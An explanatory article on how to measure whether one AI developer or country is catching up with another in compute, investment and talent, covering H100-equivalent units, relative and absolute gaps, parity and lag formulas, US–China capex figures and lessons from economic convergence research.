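# Measuring catch-up in AI compute, investment and talent across developers and countries

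## What is being compared when one AI developer or country is said to catch up with another?

Building an advanced AI system takes computing power, money and researchers. Forecasters, companies and governments track these three inputs to judge who leads in AI and whether anyone is gaining on the leader. Computing power, or compute, comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Money pays for the chips, electricity and staff, and researchers design the models and find ways to get more out of each chip. When two developers or countries are compared on one of these inputs, the leader is the one with more of it at the starting date, and the other is the follower.

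Whether one developer is catching up with another can depend on whether we compare growth rates or absolute amounts. During 2025, the compute available to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, grew at a faster rate than that of its larger rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but the absolute gap between them widened. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures this compute in units equal to the rated speed of one H100, a chip from the American designer Nvidia. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at 386,000 units at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic at 209,000 and 1.19 million on the same dates.

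These are central estimates with wide ranges. OpenAI has disclosed its capacity only as electrical power, and the estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 relies on a memo in which OpenAI assessed its rival for investors. Either statement could be false near the edges of those ranges. Both still hold with Epoch AI's alternative figure of 506,000 for OpenAI at the end of 2024, which is based on cloud bills instead of power.

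### Why forecasters follow inputs

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) tracks compute because growth in the compute used for training runs and research has been crucial to improving AI. Inputs are also visible early, since a company orders chips and builds data centres well before it releases the models that will run on them.

Spending and compute are overlapping measures. Chips and computing time account for 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which a breakdown exists, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so listing a spending gap and a compute gap as separate findings partly counts the same thing twice. The balance between two countries can also differ by input. In *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, the American research institute RAND expects state support to give Chinese AI firms talent and capital, while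 export controls led by the United States limit their compute. A claim that China is catching up is therefore unclear unless it specifies the input.

A large lead in inputs can also produce a much smaller lead in results. *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. A follower can copy methods that the leader spent money to discover, and it can get more out of fewer chips, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did. An input gap is evidence about what a developer or country can attempt.

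### Stocks, flows and training runs

A stock is the amount that exists on a given date, and a flow is the amount added or spent over a period. The roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest chip designers had shipped by late 2025, by Epoch AI's count, are a stock. The computing capacity they add each quarter is a flow, and it has doubled about every nine months since 2024. A stock and its flow can grow at different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024.

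A follower that buys more chips than the leader this year may still have a far smaller stock, because the leader is still running chips it bought earlier. Spending and investment figures are mostly flows. The number of researchers is a stock, and arriving graduates and migrants are flows into it. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* may differ from the stock of chips in use, because they include some delivered chips that are not yet online and do not explicitly deduct chips that owners have retired.

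Compute can refer to the work done or to the speed of the machines. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produced a released model, and Epoch AI tracks it in a database of more than 3,200 systems. Capacity is a speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The usual units for large fleets are PFLOPS (a million billion operations per second) and EFLOPS (1,000 PFLOPS). Training compute equals the rated speed multiplied by the running time and by the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at a third of its rated speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

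Training a released model uses only part of a developer's compute. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, which means running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A follower with far fewer chips can therefore match the leader's largest training run by using a larger share of them on one model for longer, which leaves fewer for experiments and customers. Its training compute would then be close to the leader's even though its total capacity was much smaller. Anthropic put most of its 2025 compute spending into research and training, so in the opening example its gap with OpenAI was probably smaller in R&D compute than in total capacity.

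### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ too much in speed to compare by count alone, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing a chip's specified peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that developers now widely use to train and run models. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

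The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one EFLOPS equals about 505 H100e, but only for 8-bit figures. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the same data centre has about half as many EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. An EFLOPS total given without a number format could therefore be off by a factor of two.

The larger weakness is that rated arithmetic speed leaves out memory, software and the share of time that a chip spends working. The clearest example is the H20, which Nvidia developed for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its limits on chip speed in October 2023. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. By rated speed, each is equivalent to roughly 15% of an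 H100, so together they come to only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and the article describes it as arguably more powerful than the H100 for inference.

When a language model produces text, the chip has to fetch the model's stored parameters from memory for each word or word fragment, and its arithmetic circuits often stand idle in the meantime. Faster memory then helps more than faster arithmetic. During training, a chip processes many passages of text together and does far more arithmetic for each number it fetches, so the H20's slow arithmetic is a handicap. If ChinaTalk's judgement is right, the 1.5 million H20s are worth at least 1.5 million H100s for serving users, nearly seven times their H100e figure. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a well-known scenario of AI progress, would leave them out entirely, because it counts only chips with at least about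 a quarter of the H100's performance as AI-relevant compute, and the H20 falls short of that.

The choice of unit affects measured growth in compute as well as its level. Some newer measures go beyond arithmetic speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of inference performance that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year on that index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

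Chip specifications can be uncertain. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) found 16-bit ratings from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second for variants of the Ascend 910B, a chip from the Chinese company Huawei. It found no published 8-bit rating for the chip's successor, the 910C, and assumed double the 16-bit rating. How much of the rated speed a user gets depends on the software, and ChinaTalk treats the quality of Huawei's chips and software as an open question.

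Totals in H100e also don't account for utilisation, since an idle chip adds as much as a busy one. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which works from demand, assumes that 10% to 30% of China's installed chips are running at a given moment. The range rests partly on conversations, so it is weak evidence, but the same fleet would do three times as much work at the top of the range as at the bottom.

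### Four ways to state a gap

With both amounts in one unit, the distance between leader and follower can still come out as four quite different numbers.

The relative gap is the leader's level divided by the follower's, as in the figure of 16 for American and Chinese compute. The absolute gap is the leader's level minus the follower's, in chips, dollars or people, and it shows how much more the leader could run or buy at once. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its relative gap with OpenAI while the absolute gap widened, which fully explains why the two opening statements seem to conflict.

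A follower's share of the world total depends on everyone else as well as the leader. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A follower's share can fall even as the follower gains on the leader, if third countries build faster than both. A share that accumulates over several years also responds slowly to recent changes in purchases.

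The fourth measure, the time lag, expresses the gap in months or years and can be measured backward or forward. A backward lag is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. OpenAI had 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, so it passed Anthropic's year-end level of 1.19 million during 2025, and Anthropic was less than a year behind. The six and a half months between Chinese and American models is also a backward lag, but it is based on test scores. A forward lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Estimating it requires a forecast of the follower's growth, while a backward lag requires only the leader's history.

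A follower with a forward lag of two years will reach the leader's current level in two years, but the leader will have moved on by then. When the two will be level, if ever, depends on both growth rates. Because the field grows so fast, even a short lag can mean a large gap. If the leader's compute quadruples every year, a backward lag of six months means that the leader has twice as much compute as the follower.

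### Whose compute is it?

Comparisons between countries also require deciding whether to assign compute by location, ownership or use. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, fills it with Nvidia chips and rents it to a Chinese firm. The compute is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use. Nvidia's being American doesn't affect which country the compute is assigned to under any of these rules, although it matters a great deal for export controls. A real Johor cluster involving ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the American cloud company Oracle is the biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute that China accesses remotely.

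Counting compute by its location suits questions about electricity supply or about what a government can regulate or seize on its own soil. Customs records provide some evidence of where hardware is, but smuggling makes them less reliable. Epoch AI found a mismatch between Malaysian and Chinese trade data that is consistent with unrecorded shipments of servers from Malaysia to China.

Chip ownership determines who collects rent and who can cut off a developer's access, but it is a poor guide to who builds the best models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) tracks chips by owner and notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. A comparison by ownership would credit OpenAI and Anthropic with very few chips, because they rent nearly all the chips they use.

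Use best indicates who can train and run advanced models, but it is the hardest of the three to observe because rental contracts are private. It is also not always clear which compute to count as a developer's. Amazon and Google run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI counts that compute as Anthropic's because Anthropic pays for it. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models in a similar way, but Epoch AI leaves those chips out because OpenAI did not pay for them. Such decisions may change the estimates by 10% to 25%. Use is also hard to measure when a laboratory is part of a larger company. Google DeepMind, for example, can use only some of Google's chips, and outsiders have to estimate the share.

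ChinaTalk credits China with 2.8 million H100e, of which about 1.0 million is in data centres abroad. Counting only chips located in China would therefore cut the total by more than a third. Access to rented chips is also less secure than to chips at home, because the owner's government can forbid the lease.

The country credited with investment or talent also depends on how they are counted. A data centre that an American company builds in the Gulf is American investment by ownership and Gulf investment by location. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China. A graduate of a Beijing university who works for Google in California is part of China's total when researchers are counted by education, but part of the American total when they are counted by workplace.

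## When does faster growth mean that the gap is closing?

A follower that grows faster than the leader always narrows the relative gap. The absolute gap can keep widening for years, because the leader's lower growth rate applies to a much larger amount. A low starting level also makes an increase look like a high growth rate, a distortion called the base effect. We therefore learn little about catch-up from a report that a developer tripled its compute unless we also know the levels and growth rates of both that developer and the leader.

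### From growth rates to a date

Let L be the leader's level and F the follower's. Their yearly growth factors, gL and gF, are the numbers that multiply each level in a year, so growth of 100% is a factor of 2. If the factors stay constant, after t years the leader has L × gLᵗ and the follower has F × gFᵗ. The relative gap is then:

relative gap after t years = (L/F) × (gL/gF)ᵗ

Each year multiplies the relative gap by gL/gF. When the follower grows faster, that number is below 1 and the relative gap shrinks by the same proportion every year. The two are level when the relative gap equals 1, which happens once (gF/gL)ᵗ has risen to L/F. Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides and solving for t gives:

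years to parity = ln(L/F) / ln(gF/gL)

The absolute gap follows a different rule. Over the next year the leader adds L × (gL − 1) and the follower adds F × (gF − 1). The gap shrinks only if the follower adds more, and rearranging that condition gives:

L/F < (gF − 1) / (gL − 1)

The right-hand side is the follower's percentage growth rate divided by the leader's. A follower growing at twice the leader's percentage rate therefore narrows the absolute gap only when the leader is less than twice its size. On Epoch AI's central estimates, Anthropic's compute grew by about 470% in 2025 and OpenAI's by about 350%, a ratio of 1.34. OpenAI began the year with 1.85 times Anthropic's compute, so the absolute gap widened.

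A hypothetical example shows how the two gaps move. A leader starts with 100 units of compute and doubles its compute every year, while a follower starts with 10 units and triples its compute every year.

| Year | Leader | Follower | Relative gap | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10.0 | 90 |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 6.7 | 170 |
| 2 | 400 | 90 | 4.4 | 310 |
| 3 | 800 | 270 | 3.0 | 530 |
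| 4 | 1,600 | 810 | 1.98 | 790 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,430 | 1.3 | 770 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 7,290 | 0.9 | −890 |

The relative gap falls by a third every year. The absolute gap grows until year 4, when the relative gap drops just below the threshold of 2, and then shrinks. The follower passes the leader after ln(10)/ln(1.5), or about 5.7 years. The absolute gap can therefore widen while the follower is catching up. In year 3, it is nearly six times as large as at the start, although more than half of the time to parity has passed.

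Faster growth also doesn't mean that parity is near. If the same follower grew by 110% a year instead of 200%, it would still grow faster than the leader but would need 47 years to catch up.

### Measuring the gap in time

The backward lag is the value of t that solves L / gLᵗ = F, and the forward lag is the value that solves F × gFᵗ = L. The solutions are:

backward lag = ln(L/F) / ln(gL)

forward lag = ln(L/F) / ln(gF)

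At the start of the invented case, the backward lag is 3.3 years and the forward lag is 2.1 years, both much shorter than the 5.7 years to parity. The follower reaches 100 units after 2.1 years, but by then the leader has about 428.

The forward lag is shorter than the backward lag whenever the follower is growing faster. If the two lags are almost equal, parity is far off, because 1/(years to parity) = 1/(forward lag) − 1/(backward lag).

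The backward formula assumes that the leader has always grown at its present rate. With past data, we can instead look up the date when the leader was at the follower's current level. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, calls the time between that date and the date when the follower reached the same level the time distance, and gives an example in which it grows while the relative gap shrinks. At the end of 1996, Finland had 612 internet hosts (computers connected to the internet) per 10,000 inhabitants and Slovenia had 70, a relative gap of 8.8. By August 1999, Finland had 931 and Slovenia 116, so the relative gap had fallen to 8.0, but the time distance had grown from 2.9 years to 4.8.

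Slovenia grew faster than Finland over those 32 months, by 67% against 52%. But Finland, which was growing much faster in 1994, had gone from 70 hosts to 116 in about eight months of that year. To reduce a backward lag, a follower has to grow faster than the leader did at the same level, which may be much faster than the leader is growing now. Sicherl cautions that the data may exaggerate Slovenia's slowdown, so the example is more reliable as an illustration of the measure than as a record of Slovenia's growth.

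The forward lag can also be longer than the backward lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to an index of AI models' test scores. Chinese models were about six months behind on the backward measure, but scaling01 projected that they would need 11 months (range roughly 9 to 14) to match Mythos Preview, a leading American model. We would expect a longer forward lag when the follower is improving more slowly, and the fitted lines never cross. Part of the difference may also arise because the backward figure compares two trend lines, while the forward figure compares a trend line with a single model.

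### US and Chinese capital expenditure

Capital expenditure, or capex, is company spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. *Artificial intelligence U.S. vs. China*, by the American investment manager Capital Group, puts the capex of large US technology companies at $425bn in 2025 and $791bn in 2026, and that of their Chinese counterparts at $57bn and $118bn. The estimates exclude government spending and date from 31 July 2026, so the 2026 figures are partly forecasts.

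On these figures, Chinese capex grows by 107% and US capex by 86%. Lee (2026), in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, describes the result as a slight narrowing, with the ratio of US to Chinese capex falling from about 7.5 to 6.7. But the absolute gap grows from $368bn to $673bn.

The ratio of the growth factors, 2.07 to 1.86, is 1.11, so the parity formula gives about 18 years from 2026. The absolute gap would keep widening for nearly 16 of those years. The lags are much shorter, at 3.1 years backward and 2.6 years forward, so "three years behind" and "18 years from parity" both follow from the same four numbers.

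Small changes in either growth rate shift the parity date substantially. In the table, the 2026 levels stay fixed and one future growth rate at a time changes by ten percentage points.

| Chinese growth | US growth | Years from 2026 to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 107% | 86% | 18 |
| 117% | 86% | 12 |
| 97% | 86% | 33 |
| 107% | 96% | 35 |
| 107% | 76% | 12 |

The formula divides by the logarithm of gF/gL, which is close to zero when the two growth factors are similar. A modest error in either factor can then change the result substantially. If Chinese growth were 21 points lower, it would equal US growth and China would never reach parity.

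Neither growth rate could last for 18 years. If US capex rose by 86% a year, it would exceed $50,000 trillion by then, hundreds of times the world's current annual output. The 18-year figure measures how slowly the relative gap is closing at current rates and is not a forecast for 2044.

China's growth advantage may not last into 2027. The credit-rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140bn in 2026 and $165bn in 2027, and six US companies to go from more than $785bn to nearly $1 trillion, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* (2026). Chinese spending would then grow by 18% in 2027 and US spending by about 27%, widening the relative gap from 5.6 to about 6.1. The research firm Rhodium Group expects faster Chinese growth. It forecasts that spending by 13 Chinese companies will rise from 932bn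 yuan in 2026 to more than 1.2 trillion in 2027, an increase of at least 29%, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). That would roughly match Moody's figure for US growth and leave the relative gap about the same.

Company guidance for later years is consistent with this. Alibaba told investors in November 2026 that its investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and Tencent expects its capex to fall after 2027, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), a Chinese-language report on their earnings calls.

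The 2026 growth rate of Chinese companies' spending depends heavily on ByteDance. *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, reports that the company spent about US$25bn in 2025 and was discussing as much as US$70bn for 2026. The article's unnamed sources called the plan preliminary. Capital Group takes its ByteDance numbers from Bloomberg, which also reported a plan of up to $70bn. If Capital Group used $25bn and $70bn, spending by the other Chinese companies in its total grew from $32bn to $48bn, or by 50%, far more slowly than spending by the US companies.

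The low end of one source's range for ByteDance's 2026 capex is 400bn yuan, or about $59bn. At that level, the Chinese total would fall to about $107bn and the relative gap would be 7.4, almost unchanged from 2025. The choice of companies can also reverse the comparison. World Journal's *中美科技巨頭AI投資風格大不同 中企主要投向硬體* (2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that leading Chinese internet companies will spend nearly $66bn in 2026, up 77%. That total is smaller than ByteDance's upper figure alone, so it must either exclude ByteDance or assume it spends much less. With Chinese growth at 77% and US growth at 86%, the relative gap would widen.

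### The base year and growth from near zero

A growth rate between two dates depends on where the comparison starts. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises an article by the Jinduan Research Institute that compares the capex of seven Chinese internet companies with that of four American ones. The American companies spent six times as much in 2020 and ten times as much in 2024. Combining these figures with Capital Group's extends the series, with ratios of 7.5 for 2025 and 6.7 for 2026. China is catching up quickly if the comparison starts in 2024, but has made no progress if it starts in 2020.

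Joining the two series is also unreliable because Jinduan gives few sources and leaves out ByteDance, which Capital Group includes. Without ByteDance's $25bn, Capital Group's relative gap for 2025 would be about 13, so the apparent improvement from 10 to 7.5 may be due entirely to the change in companies. A more reliable comparison would keep the list of companies fixed and calculate growth from several starting years. Statistical tests of convergence go further by using every year in the series.

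The base effect is strongest when the follower starts near zero. In the data that Sicherl used, Romania went from 0.8 internet hosts per 10,000 inhabitants to 3.5 during 1996, a rise of more than 330%. Finland grew by 47% that year but added 195 hosts per 10,000 people, while Romania added fewer than 3. Romania's figure for 1993 rounds to 0.0, so a growth rate from that year can't be calculated. Rounding matters even slightly above zero, because a reported rise from 0.2 to 0.8 could be anything from a tripling to more than a fivefold increase. In such cases the levels are more informative than the growth rate, and an analyst should not extrapolate until the follower's base is large enough to measure.

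### Year-on-year and year-to-date rates

Companies report spending by quarter, and the choice of period can change the result as much as the base year can. A year-on-year rate compares a quarter with the same quarter of the previous year. A year-to-date rate compares total spending since the start of the year with the total for the same months of the previous year, so it responds more slowly when spending speeds up.

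Lee reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 64.7bn yuan in the first quarter of 2026, up 18% year on year, and contrasts this with a rise of about 86% at Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. But the American figure is for the second quarter. In that quarter, Alibaba's capex rose 75%, Tencent's rose 176% and Baidu's nearly tripled. Their combined spending more than doubled from a year earlier to about 132bn yuan, so it grew faster than the American companies' spending in the same quarter. Over the first half of 2026, the Chinese companies' spending rose about 70% year on year, which is below the American second-quarter rate.

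A year-on-year rate also doesn't show what happened in the months in between. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* describes Alibaba's capex of 50.5bn yuan in the third quarter of 2026 as a 60% surge. That is correct year on year, but capex had fallen by about 25% from 67.7bn yuan in the second quarter. According to the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007), the Dutch statistics office prefers to call a year-on-year figure "higher" rather than "increased", because "increased" might suggest a continuous rise.

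The timing of payments causes further swings. Tencent's managers said their prepayments in the second and third quarters of 2026 were unusually high and would come down. Comparing whole calendar years for both sides, as Capital Group does, smooths out much of this.

### "Times" and "per cent"

Tencent's spending rose 176% in the second quarter, to 2.76 times its level a year earlier (the original 100% plus the 176% increase). BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, called this a near three-fold increase. Rounding 2.76 to 2.8 and then writing "up 280%" would imply 3.8 times as much, and would overstate Tencent's quarterly spending as 73bn yuan instead of about 53bn. The phrase "2.8 times more" can lead to the same mistake. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that some people take "three times more than" to mean the original plus three times the original, and suggests "three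 times as much as" instead.

Capital Group's total for China in 2026 is 2.07 times its total for 2025. Misreading this as "up 207%" puts a growth factor of 3.07 into the parity formula, which shortens the calculated time to parity from 18 years to less than four.

Percentages and percentage points are also easy to mix up. The OECD handbook notes that subtracting one percentage from another gives a difference in percentage points, not a percentage change. Chinese capex growth of 107% is 21 percentage points, or 24%, higher than US growth of 86%. At these rates the relative gap falls by about 10% a year, so neither of those differences measures how fast it is closing.

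### Choosing a measure

The relative gap is the best measure of whether a follower is converging, and it is fairly stable when forecasts for both sides move together. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs expected leading Chinese companies to spend more than $70bn in 2026, while planned US investment was around $490bn (Semafor, 2025). Capital Group's estimates nine months later were more than 60% higher for both countries, though the companies counted may differ. Between the two sets of estimates, the ratio of US to Chinese spending fell only from 7.0 to 6.7, while the absolute gap grew from $420bn to $673bn.

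Absolute gaps matter when we want to know how many more users the leader could serve or how many more large projects it could run at once. A "widening gap" often refers to this measure. Moody's expects the gap in installed computing capacity to widen, and Crowdfund Insider reports International Energy Agency figures for data centre capacity that provide an example. The United States had 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and China had 28, and the agency expects them to have 100 and 67 by 2030. The absolute gap would grow from 24 gigawatts to 33, while the ratio of US to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

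A forward lag suits questions about a head start, such as how soon a follower could afford a training run as large as the leader's latest. Lags also let analysts compare inputs measured in different units. Sicherl found that in 1997 Italy was 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in economic output per person but 1.6 years behind it in internet hosts. Analysts could compare a country's position in chips, spending and researchers in the same way, if their data on the leader go back far enough.

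A parity date is useful for asking who will eventually have more, but only if it is given as a range and there is some reason to expect the growth rates to last. The date also depends on whether it refers to a flow or a stock. Suppose the numbers in the invented case are yearly chip purchases, neither side owned any chips before year 0, and no chips wear out. The follower buys more chips than the leader in year 6 but still owns fewer, at 10,930 against 12,700. Its total overtakes the leader's only in year 7.

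## How can a real catch-up trend be told apart from noise and selection?

The parity formula and other gap measures assume that the recorded amounts are correct and that the list of countries or companies is settled. If a starting figure is wrong, or the list contains only followers that succeeded, they can show catch-up that never happened. Economists ran into both problems in the 1980s and 1990s while debating whether poorer countries' incomes were catching up with those of richer countries. Their work was about national economies, so the applications to AI below are our own inferences from it.

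### Beta- and sigma-convergence

Economists use two main tests of catch-up within a group. To test for beta-convergence, they fit a line relating each country's growth to the logarithm of its initial level. A negative slope means that countries that started lower tended to grow faster. Sigma-convergence means that the spread of levels shrinks over time, usually measured by the standard deviation of their logarithms. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so this measure captures relative gaps.

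Beta-convergence can occur without sigma-convergence. Suppose one country stays at 100 units while another goes from 10 to 1,000. The country that started lower grew faster, so the slope is negative, but one country still has ten times as much as the other.

Random shocks can have a similar effect even when nobody overtakes anybody. Young, Higgins and Levy (2008), in *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence*, derive the relation for a group of economies heading for the same growth path. If β is the slope with its sign reversed, then:

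variance now ≈ (1 − β)² × variance before + variance of the shocks

When β is 0.5, each country's expected distance from the average halves, which by itself would cut the variance to a quarter. A starting variance of 0.08 would fall to 0.02, but shocks with a variance above 0.06 would leave the spread wider than before. Beta-convergence is necessary for sigma-convergence but does not guarantee it.

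Across 3,058 American counties, incomes grew faster in poorer counties between 1970 and 1998, yet the standard deviation of log income per person rose from 0.273 to 0.289. The spread widened significantly within 24 states and narrowed significantly within only two. Young and colleagues suggest that incomes in most counties may have been converging while a minority of counties at the top moved further ahead.

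The size of the units compared may also matter. In *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis*, Sala-i-Martin (1996) found strong evidence of both kinds of convergence among US states. In AI, comparing countries could likewise give a different result from comparing developers.

### Galton's fallacy

Francis Galton, the founder of regression analysis, noticed that the sons of tall fathers tended to be shorter than their fathers. But the fathers of tall sons also tended to be shorter than their sons, so heights were not becoming more alike. Friedman (1992) argues in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* that economists often mistake this effect, regression toward the mean, for convergence.

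A recorded starting level combines the true level with measurement error and temporary luck. The countries with the lowest recorded levels therefore include unusually many whose figures were too low. When later figures come closer to the truth, those countries appear to have grown fast. The opposite happens at the top, so purely random errors still produce a negative slope when growth is plotted against starting level.

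Quah (1993), in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis*, shows that a slope of either sign on initial levels is compatible with an unchanging distribution of incomes. Bliss (1999), in *Galton's Fallacy and Economic Convergence*, points out that Friedman and Quah mean different things by "Galton's fallacy". For both Friedman and Quah, however, a negative slope does not prove that countries are becoming more equal.

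If two countries both triple their compute in a year, but analysts underestimated the follower's starting amount by half, the follower's compute will appear to have grown sixfold. That one error makes the follower seem to be catching up when it isn't.

| | Start | One year later | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 400 | 1,200 | 3 |
| Follower, true | 100 | 300 | 3 |
| Follower, as recorded | 50 | 300 | 6 |

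The true relative gap is 4 at both dates, so the follower is not gaining. But the recorded gap falls from 8 to 4, and by the parity formula, the two countries would be level after another two years. If analysts had missed half of the follower's compute at both dates, they would have recorded 50 and 150, which gives the correct growth factor but too low a level.

Friedman takes one check from the statistician Harold Hotelling, who in 1933 reviewed a book claiming that businesses were converging in size. The book had grouped firms by size in the first year. Hotelling objected that grouping them by size in the last year would have made them appear to diverge.

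Friedman did the same test for productivity in 16 industrialised countries from 1950 to 1979. Growth had a clear negative relation to the 1950 level but essentially none to the 1979 level, once he excluded Japan and the United States. He still accepted that the countries had converged, because the fallacy alone would have produced a much closer positive relation to the 1979 level. Bliss rejected this use of final levels. Cannon and Duck (2000) defended it in a reply with the same title as his paper.

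For Hotelling, the real test was whether the spread among individual firms kept falling. But that test relies on the data being equally accurate in every year, a weakness Friedman credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with pointing out. If the early figures contain more random error, they exaggerate the early spread, and later improvements in measurement look like convergence.

To test whether one AI developer is really catching up with another, we can calculate how large an error in the starting figure would remove the apparent gain. On the central estimates given earlier, OpenAI had 1.85 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 and 1.46 times a year later. If Anthropic had really started with about 264,000 H100e instead of 209,000, the two companies' compute would have grown at the same rate, so an underestimate of about a fifth could account for Anthropic's entire apparent gain.

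### Baumol, De Long and the choice of sample

Baumol (1986), in *Productivity Growth, Convergence, and Welfare*, used historical data that the economist Angus Maddison had compiled for 16 industrialised countries. In 1870 the most productive of them, Australia, produced about eight times as much per hour worked as Japan, the least productive. By 1979 the ratio between the top country and the bottom one was about two. Baumol's fitted line was:

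annual growth in % = 5.25 − 0.75 × ln(output per work-hour in 1870)

The line accounted for 88% of the variation in growth between countries, so it seemed that little besides a country's starting position had mattered.

De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, replied that the sample made this result almost inevitable, because Maddison had deliberately studied countries that became rich. A country that was poor in 1870 could be on his list only if it had grown fast, and countries that were fairly prosperous in 1870 but then fell behind were left out. The list included Norway but not Spain, and Canada but not Argentina.

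De Long instead chose countries by what was known about them at the start. He took those with an 1870 income per person at least equal to Finland's, the second poorest on Maddison's list. This removed Japan and added Argentina, Chile, East Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Portugal and Spain. To check that contemporaries had thought well of the added countries, he looked at where British and French investors had put their money by 1913. Four of the five countries with the most such investment per person were in his sample.

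| | Maddison's 16 | De Long's 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of growth on 1870 income | −0.995 | −0.566 |
| Spread of log income, 1870 | 0.411 | 0.315 |
| Spread of log income, 1979 | 0.145 | 0.329 |

The slope of −0.566 still assumes no errors in the 1870 incomes. When De Long assumed that those errors were as large as the other unexplained variation in growth, the slope became +0.110, with a standard error of 0.283. At the other extreme, where error causes all the scatter, it was +1.381. *Econometric aspects of convergence* (Smith, 2024), a survey of these methods, shows why the true value lies between such extremes.

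The slope is too uncertain to show much by itself, and a single country can change its sign. Under the same middle assumption about error, adding Japan changes it to −0.314, while leaving out Australia raises it to +0.769. The unchanged spread is stronger evidence for De Long's view, because random errors in the 1870 figures would have inflated the measured spread for that year, so the true spread probably grew.

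Baumol anticipated part of this criticism. He warned about errors in the 1870 data and found a slightly positive slope in his wider sample of 72 countries from 1950 to 1980. He also reported that the countries that were wealthiest in 1950 or 1960 had converged, though less strongly than Maddison's 16. According to Smith, Baumol and his co-author Edward Wolff largely accepted De Long's specific criticisms. Smith also describes newer studies that find convergence across countries since 2000, so a failure to find convergence in one period does not rule it out in the next.

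A list of today's frontier AI developers has the same selection problem, though this is our inference, not De Long's. Any company on the list that started small must have grown extremely fast to get there. Suppose a leader grows from 100 units of compute to 1,000, while ten start-ups begin with 5 units each. Two of them reach 200 and the other eight reach only 10. A list of developers with at least 100 units today would include only the leader and the two successful start-ups, and the leader's compute would go from 20 times that of each listed start-up to 5 times. For the typical start-up, that ratio rose from 20 to 100, and the ten together grew by a slightly smaller factor than the leader.

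An analyst can expose this bias by drawing up the list from information available at the starting date, such as every company that had raised a certain sum by then, and following all of them, including those that closed or were sold. Missing data can bring the bias back. De Long noted that countries with good historical accounts tend to be the ones that became rich, and failed AI companies probably leave fewer records of their compute than successful ones. Repeating the calculation with each developer left out in turn also helps, since a list of six or seven companies is even more sensitive to one member than De Long's 22 countries were.

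Looking only at successful companies biases conclusions about whether followers in general catch up, but it doesn't bias a judgment about whether one named company has caught up with another.

### Better coverage recorded as growth

A total can rise because researchers find more of what already existed. Economics has a recent example of changing coverage making countries appear to converge. In 2013 Dani Rodrik used data from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization to report that poorer countries were catching up in manufacturing productivity. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2026) argue in *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* that those data are unsuitable because the underlying surveys leave out many small or unregistered firms and probably many informal workers.

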